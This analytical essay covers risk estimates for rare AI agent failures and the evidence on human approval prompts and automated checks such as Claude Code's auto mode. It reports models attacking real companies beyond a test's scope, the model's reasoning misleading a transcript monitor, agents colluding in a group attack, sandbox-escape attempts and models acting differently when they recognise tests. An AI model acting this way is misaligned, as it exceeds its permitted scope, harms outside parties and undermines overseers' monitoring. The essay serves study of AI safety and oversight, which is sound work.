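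The same reasoning misled a monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts afterwards. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The detection rate d in the rule of three can therefore depend on how a model explains its behaviour, even when nobody finds evidence that the model is trying to deceive the monitor.

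### The chance of the situation and the chance of harm in it

A serious failure often needs an unusual situation. In these incidents, the internet was open by mistake, nobody had said which systems were in scope, and in several cases the model could not reach its target or had failed to find the flag there. For a situation like this one, the overall rate of harm is the product of two probabilities:

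P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm given situation)

A full estimate of the risk would multiply the chance of each situation that could lead to harm by the chance of harm in that situation, then add up the results. A clean record limits only this total, so an agent with a clean record could still be very likely to cause harm in a situation that seldom arises.

To estimate the second factor, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

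Suppose that a situation like this arises once in 100 million runs, and that a model does severe harm in 80% of those cases. Its overall rate of severe harm is then 8 in a billion, so a designer who observed ten million runs would have about a 92% chance of seeing no failures. If a company ran 1,000 tests that all had the same flaw, it should expect about 800 severe failures, even though the model had not changed.

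Finding 7 runs in 481 million transcripts does not give an estimate of risk. The rate is about one in 69 million, but roughly 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without a connection cannot break into an outside company. Among the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of access, the rate is about one in 1.3 million. In the July review, which found six of the seven runs among 141,006, it was one in 23,500. The highest of these rates is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, and even the highest includes many runs in which the model could solve the exercise as intended. Adding a billion transcripts of arithmetic practice to the search would cut the first rate to about a third of its value without making any model safer.

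Small details can also greatly change the chance of harm. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. After Opus 4.7 had found the real company's website, it interacted with the site in about 69% of replays. When the researchers added a notice from the site that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read the site without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero. When the internal research model had a clear way to report that the task was broken, just after its target had shut down, it abandoned the exercise every time.

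Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Adding signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went beyond its sandbox about as often as before. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next action, and in 40% when given three turns earlier. So the chance of harm may range from zero to very high across versions of the same situation, and a designer who has measured it in one version knows only a little about the others.

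### Failures with a common cause

The seven runs represent fewer than seven separate events. One outside partner built all the exercises, and in four of the runs the model attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company. Whatever misled the model in one run was therefore also present in others.

OpenAI had a much larger case in July 2026, four months after its clean monitoring report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually been given a test task that was accidentally impossible.

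That report may have been accurate, since it covered staff members' coding agents and the agents in July were taking a cybersecurity test. But anyone who used the March record to predict the July test would have been badly wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments. If 50,000 agents had each had an independent 3 in 10 million chance of failing, the expected number of failures would have been 0.015, and 700 failures would have been practically impossible.

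When failures come in groups, the rule of three limits the number of groups. Ten million clean runs would still leave room for 300 group failures in the next billion runs. If each involved 700 agents, 210,000 agents would fail. The damage can also grow faster than the number of agents. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

A company that replaces many employees with copies of one model risks having many of them fail in the same way. Employees have different habits and doubts, so some of them will probably object to a bad plan. The copies all have the same training, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead many. A record of good behaviour from many copies is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be.

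### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

Designers who favour light safeguards can point out that the incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards. Anthropic tested those safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents and found that its filters for hacking requests would have blocked all three, and the automatic check in Claude Code would have stopped two. This is a good reason to expect fewer such incidents among customers, but a much weaker reason to lighten the safeguards, because they would have prevented the harm.

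The automatic check would have missed one of the incidents. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the attack looked so much like a normal exercise, which the check had instructions to permit. Anthropic does not use either safeguard in its cybersecurity tests, where models are given the most dangerous tasks, because both would flag too much of the intended work.

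This kind of failure can also happen when a model is given internet access deliberately. Anthropic notes an incident, separate from the four, that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

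Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible and would mean that P(situation) is small for most customers. But the company also built simulated tasks in ordinary software engineering, data work and system administration that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox boundary. The table compares how often models tried to cross that boundary with how often they did severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise.

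| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Trying to leave a sandbox is usually less serious than breaking into a company, and Anthropic chose tasks that gave the models a reason to try. But customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions that led to severe harm in its exercise arise in real use, so nobody can yet estimate P(situation).

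The later models did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, and Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to leave the sandbox. This is real progress, but it is less clear that models improve steadily from one generation to the next. In the capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did severe harm less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and much of the apparent improvement comes from how badly Mythos 5 did. A 30% rate of severe harm is also still high if the situation comes up repeatedly. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one doing severe harm would be about 97%.

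In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models it had examined, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, letting the model take up to ten more actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The model might have stopped later, but its good behaviour in the original run seems to have been partly luck, which shows how a single incident, whether reassuring or alarming, can mislead a designer.

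The most serious doubt about the 80% and 30% figures is whether the simulation resembled real conditions. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, the model had correctly said that it thought the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 said so in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but took the people or companies it met for bots or actors. Breaking into a simulated company harms nobody, and a model that has recognised the simulation may deserve less blame for the break-in.

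Because of this doubt, 30% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that Opus 5 would attack a real company in the same position. The danger remains, though, because Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation when it attacked real computers. A model that is careful only when it thinks the consequences are real must be good at recognising when they are, and two of the models in the four incidents were not. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to the problem, because models practise largely in simulated environments and may learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

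### What pre-release tests can find

Developers can look for rare failures before release by creating the dangerous situations themselves. This lets them measure P(harm given situation) without waiting for the situation to arise by chance. If a model completed 150 runs of one scenario without causing severe harm, the rule of three would put its rate of severe harm in that scenario below 2%, and several thousand such runs would lower the limit to below 0.1%. For a known danger, this kind of testing is much more efficient than collecting millions of ordinary runs.

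But testers can only test situations they have thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one to its standard tests. It is also adapting its tests to cover impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs that last thousands of turns, and it expects that other gaps remain.

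A good result in one scenario may not carry over to a similar one. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, including Mythos 5, which did severe harm in 82% of the capture-the-flag runs. The simulation could expose a model prone to such attacks, since a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. But a developer who had tested Mythos 5 only in this simulation would have had no warning of the harm it did in the capture-the-flag runs.

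Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise the test. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic found its models recognising some tests and changing their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more often than researchers realise. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, but in the capture-the-flag replication, thinking that the environment was fake seems to have made models behave worse. A designer therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than test results.

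Anthropic's risk report distinguishes misalignment that appears across a wide range of inputs from misalignment that depends on the context. A large set of varied tests should find the first kind fairly quickly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that the company's arguments against the second kind are weaker versions of its arguments against the first, because people have fewer chances to notice a model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances. The company adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. This argument, like others that rely on what models cannot do, will weaken as models improve.

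Tests can also miss a difference between two models even when the developer has both to compare. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with and one without early forms of some exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made its task impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

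The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, it trained a version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such exercises and measured how much each version distorted the evidence to justify its actions. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely before it analysed the incidents.

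## Does asking a person for approval make agents safer?

Tests before release miss some failures, so many products have the agent ask a person for permission and rely on that person to refuse dangerous actions. More requests give the person more chances to refuse, but also more to read, most of it about harmless actions.

### An experiment with planted commands

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its automatic check would become the default in Claude Code and published an experiment that tested people and the check on the same commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved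 it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
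| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures suggest that a person adds little as a backup to the check. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a typical tester behind the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

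Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop may come from careless testers being over-represented among those who had seen many prompts. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

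With 1,053 testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the result. The design is a bigger worry, because Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to support a change it had already decided to make. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made the check look more effective than it would on commands that are harder to judge, such as deleting a git branch that someone else may need. But clearly dangerous commands should also be easier for people to spot.

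The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes two earlier experiments on browser warnings that suggest how much this can matter. In one, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the other, 47% of all participants heeded a warning on a bank's website, compared with 64% of those using their own passwords. If the testers' 13.6% rose by the same proportion, it would be between 18% and 19%. Developers who know their own code might do better still, but they would have to do nearly four times as well as the testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

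### What people do with prompts in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, which is plausible, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts and somebody who never read any would approve 100%, so it is hard to distinguish the two by their approval rates. In the experiment, the researchers could tell the difference because they knew which command was dangerous.

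Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. The difference shows that people will refuse an agent when they have an opinion about its request. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. If those sessions are as risky as the rest, a prompt that stops 13.6% of dangerous commands when people see it stops only about 10% overall. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic reports that the share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

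Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The rate was lower with the automatic check at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

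This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because people choose their own mode and flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, the flagged sessions would include about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven automatic ones, which would reverse the ranking. The ranking holds only if automatic sessions are less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones, and Anthropic does not publish the two rates.

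### What outside researchers found

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and lost documents, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm. Problems with the user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not tell the user enough (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

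People don't file reports when a prompt prevents a deletion, so 105 in 290 is not the rate at which approval fails. Extra prompts would not have helped the 31 users who could not tell what they were approving. Such prompts might have protected some of the other 80, but Zhong and colleagues think people switch prompts off largely because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

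More than three-quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. This is sensible if the prompt makes the risky part visible. But the figures come from volunteers judging their own behaviour, and people are poor judges of how well they are supervising an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when something visibly failed, but when they missed defects that caused no visible failure, they were often highly confident. In an experiment with 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), reported in *Are You Sure?*, only 8.6% noticed that someone had compromised their agent.

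*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether people supervise an assistant better when they set rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, described in plain language, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

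| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Every action in the test that involved private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all of them without stopping any useful work. Ten of the 35 people chose that rule, and 23 chose "ask". All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

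The second group's result casts doubt on the view that fewer prompts make people more careful. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three others, and people still approved 46% of the seven. The group asked about every action approved 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. So removing eight harmless prompts did not improve people's judgement of the rest. Participants got through a day of 18 prompts in a few minutes, which may have been too short a time for fatigue to set in.

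Yan's experiment also dealt with milder actions than Anthropic's. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many people might welcome it, so approving it isn't clearly a mistake. Some people in the third group were also recruited after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among those assigned at random.

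### Warnings that people heeded

Software has asked people for permission for decades, often with poor results. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to app permissions and had limited understanding of them. Windows Vista asked for approval before any change that needed administrator rights. In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Fathi reported in 2008 that home users with those rights approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after an update. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, compared with 83% when the prompts were redesigned. Microsoft planned to show fewer prompts in the next version of Windows and put more useful information in them.

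The Vista prompts also reduced unnecessary use of administrator rights, even when users didn't read the prompts. Many programs had required rights they didn't need, and each prompt now annoyed their customers, so software makers changed the programs. The number of applications and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Prompts could put similar pressure on the makers of agents to request less access, although users who bypass the prompts remove that pressure.

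Browser warnings have a better record. Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. When warned that a site contained malicious software or was trying to steal passwords, between 9% and 23% of people continued, depending on the browser and the warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, also found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings, and that their browsing history affected whether they heeded one.

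By contrast, people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it could not verify a site's identity. Part of the reason may be that these warnings are often false alarms caused by a badly configured but legitimate site, whereas warnings about malicious sites are almost always right. Frequency seems to matter too. The most common kind of identity problem accounted for 56% of Chrome's identity warnings, and people clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. But the design of the warning probably matters as well. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of the equivalent warnings, which looked different and by default did not return once somebody had accepted a site.

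Most permission prompts for agents resemble the identity warnings. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, refusing is wrong the other 999 times, and users will learn from experience to approve. Prompts that appear only when an automatic check flags an action are justified more often. In the earlier invented example, the check blocked 58 actions, of which 8 were dangerous, so about one block in seven was justified. The malware warnings are right far more often than that, so users might not heed even these prompts as much.

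### Doubting the model but trusting the reviewer

A designer who adds a permission prompt because the model may be hostile usually also assumes that the person answering the prompt is attentive and understands the command. The protection depends on both the pessimistic assumption about the model and this very optimistic one about the person.

In the earlier minimax example, strict checks cut the loss from a misaligned model from 1,000 to 50 but add 20 in friction. If those checks are prompts that stop 13.6% of the harm, the loss falls to about 884, including the friction. Someone who consistently assumes the worst would use the tired reviewer's 5%, which gives 970. The prompts would still be the minimax choice, since 970 is less than 1,000, but they would provide little of the protection that justified the friction.

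The expected-cost rule needs the same correction. In the database example, a ten-second prompt cost $0.17 and guarded against an expected loss of $1. If the prompt prevents that loss 13.6% of the time, the testers' rate, it is worth only $0.14. At the early-session rate of 17%, it roughly breaks even. After 50 prompts, it is worth $0.05, less than a third of its cost.

Somebody who approves by reflex does not spend ten seconds on a prompt. If each click takes two seconds, a prompt costs about $0.03, and even the tired reviewer's prompt is worth having. This estimate leaves out the time the agent waits for an answer and the effect of the interruption on the developer's other work. The inputs are too rough to settle whether an ordinary prompt is slightly better or slightly worse than none. Either way, it leaves at least 83% of the expected loss in place, so a company that needs to keep a severe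 harm very unlikely cannot rely on it. If the yearly chance of such a harm were 1%, prompts that caught 13.6% of cases would lower it to 0.86%.

### When approval is worth asking for

People can stop more dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in a session and one of them, equally likely to come at any point, is dangerous. Suppose also that people stop 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is 6.5%. If it asks only about the 50 actions ranked riskiest, and a rough ranking puts the dangerous one among them 70% of the time, the chance rises to about 12%. To match asking about everything, the ranking needs to include the dangerous action in those 50 only about 38% of the time.

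*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer was reliable for the first 25 reviews and then tired steadily. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked 64% of actions. No human took part, and Turan points out that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Both calculations depend on how steeply real people's attention falls, and Anthropic's two figures are only a rough guide to that.

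Giving users better information helps more clearly than showing them fewer prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that most approval prompts in commercial products use the least informative format, a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of prompt. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report, which looks fine unless the user knows that the agent built it from raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, each judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

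| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

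Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues caution that their data are also consistent with no effect. Stating the consequence made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts.

Even with the plainest prompt, participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The studies also differ in their participants and tasks, but the gap is consistent with people checking requests more carefully when unsafe ones are more common. The better prompts would probably also catch a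 smaller share of unsafe requests in everyday use than they did here.

More informative prompts take longer to read, so they suit decisions with more at stake. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the fullest prompt costs about $0.55 and the plainest about $0.27. If each prompt works as well as it did in the study, and the expected loss from a request is $1, the two have nearly the same net benefit, at $0.21 and $0.18. If the expected loss is $10, the net benefits are about $7.03 and $4.23. These figures leave out safe requests that people wrongly refused. Such refusals were more common with the fullest prompt, which would be a reason not to use it for routine actions.

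Reversibility is a good guide to which actions should require approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts say whether and how the user can reverse an action, and warn more strongly about irreversible ones. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a private key, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents that could see what each command had changed noticed and undid the damage in 8, leaving the other 3 for the user to catch in a final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the system succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted users less.

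A final review shows what actually changed, but it still depends on somebody reading it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed defects in finished work too, so accepting a long list of changes with one click could be as weak a safeguard as approving a long series of prompts. Listing deletions and changes outside the project first would help, since people say they look at these most closely.

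Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its automatic check did much better than the testers. The advice is consistent with the experiment if the reviewer knows the system and, unlike a tester on their sixtieth prompt, has few of these decisions to make, for example approving one database migration a week.

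An agent can also ask the user to approve its plan before it starts work. The plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge. In the branch clean-up, a developer who reads "delete 14 branches on the shared server" can object without decoding a pattern. But the agent may not follow a plan after the user approves it. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner described approving an action and then watching the agent do something unexpected. Approval protects the user only if something else restricts the agent to the plan, such as a credential that can delete only those 14 branches.

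## How strict should automatic checks be?

An automatic check applies the same standard all day, so a designer can choose how strict to make it and expect it to stay that way. A stricter setting stops more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Claude Code has an automatic check called auto mode, which stopped far more planted commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. It is a good example because Anthropic has published error rates for both a strict version and a more lenient one.

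### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the check. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, because those tools cannot change anything, and edit files inside the project folder. Commands the user has chosen to always allow also run without it. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a second language model for approval. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python script run, because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

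The second model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". Actions it clears go ahead, but when it flags one, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slow reasoning runs only occasionally. The check treats anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and by default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in.

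The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Leaving out the explanations stops the agent from arguing for a dangerous action. Injected instructions usually arrive in tool results, so a separate scan looks for them there and warns the agent. Anthropic found that the check was worse at catching overeager actions when the model also received the explanations and results. The check missed the fewest dangerous actions when the model received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

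Leaving out the results also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the check cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

### What the second look changes

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
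|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted those extra misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

With only 52 overeager cases, the miss rates are very uncertain. A rate of 17% means nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure isn't a whole number of cases, so it is probably an average over several runs. Three or four misses out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 18%. These ranges overlap, but the second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so the two stages together must miss at least as many as the first alone, though how many more is uncertain.

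The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a check to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

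Better instructions may not solve the whole problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that some requests leave out information that no model can supply, however capable. If a developer says "clean up old branches" and has a private reason to keep one of them, the agent can find out only by asking.

### A million actions

Suppose that agents take a million actions and that 100 of them are dangerous, an invented rate. Anthropic's error rates would then give these results:

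| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 93 | About 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | About 4,000 | 2% |

The fast filter alone stops about ten more dangerous actions and blocks about 81,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 7,800 extra wrong blocks for each extra dangerous action stopped. Because the set of overeager cases is small, this ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3,500 to 20,000. The ratio would also be ten times higher if dangerous actions were ten times rarer.

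The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same point about network intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack, it could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be.

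The base rate also matters when a company cites blocks as evidence that a check is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the check is "doing real work". With a false positive rate of 0.4%, though, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

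### When a block is worth its cost

A designer can work out how suspicious a check should be from the costs of its two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, given what the check knows about it. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless action and L the loss from letting a dangerous one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

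pL > (1 − p)c

which rearranges to

p > c/(c + L)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the check should block only actions that are more likely than not to be dangerous. But L is usually much larger than c, which puts the threshold far below 50%. The table shows the threshold for a loss of $10,000, and how large the loss would have to be to justify using the fast filter alone, given its 7,800 extra wrong blocks.

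| What happens after a wrong block | c | Threshold if L is $10,000 | Loss at which the fast filter alone pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds another way | $0.05 | 0.0005% | $390 |
| A developer spends a minute on it | $1 | 0.01% | $7,800 |
| An overnight job stops | $100 | 1% | $780,000 |

Strict checking is worthwhile even against fairly small losses if the agent can recover from a block without help. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. According to Anthropic, a wrong block therefore usually means a single retry, whereas ending the session after every block would make long tasks impractical.

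The saving is smaller if some blocks still reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent finds an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of refusals. If the agent resolves half of wrong blocks at five cents each and a person handles the other half at a dollar each, c averages about 53 cents, so retrying cuts the cost of strictness by only about half.

Retries also work less well when blocks are frequent. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the task if no user is available. At the fast filter's 8.5% rate, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. An agent blocked by the fast filter alone would also get no explanation, because the filter outputs only a yes or a no.

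Blocking a safe action is occasionally as harmful as allowing a dangerous one. Willison (2026) describes an outside test in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down.

Since L varies from one action to another, the threshold should vary too. Auto mode applies this idea roughly. It never examines ordinary edits in the project folder, which amounts to a threshold of 100%. At the other extreme, Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

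### Tests with deliberate attacks

Ordinary traffic contains few attacks, so developers also test checks on cases built to defeat them. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, describes a pilot in which it inserted harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

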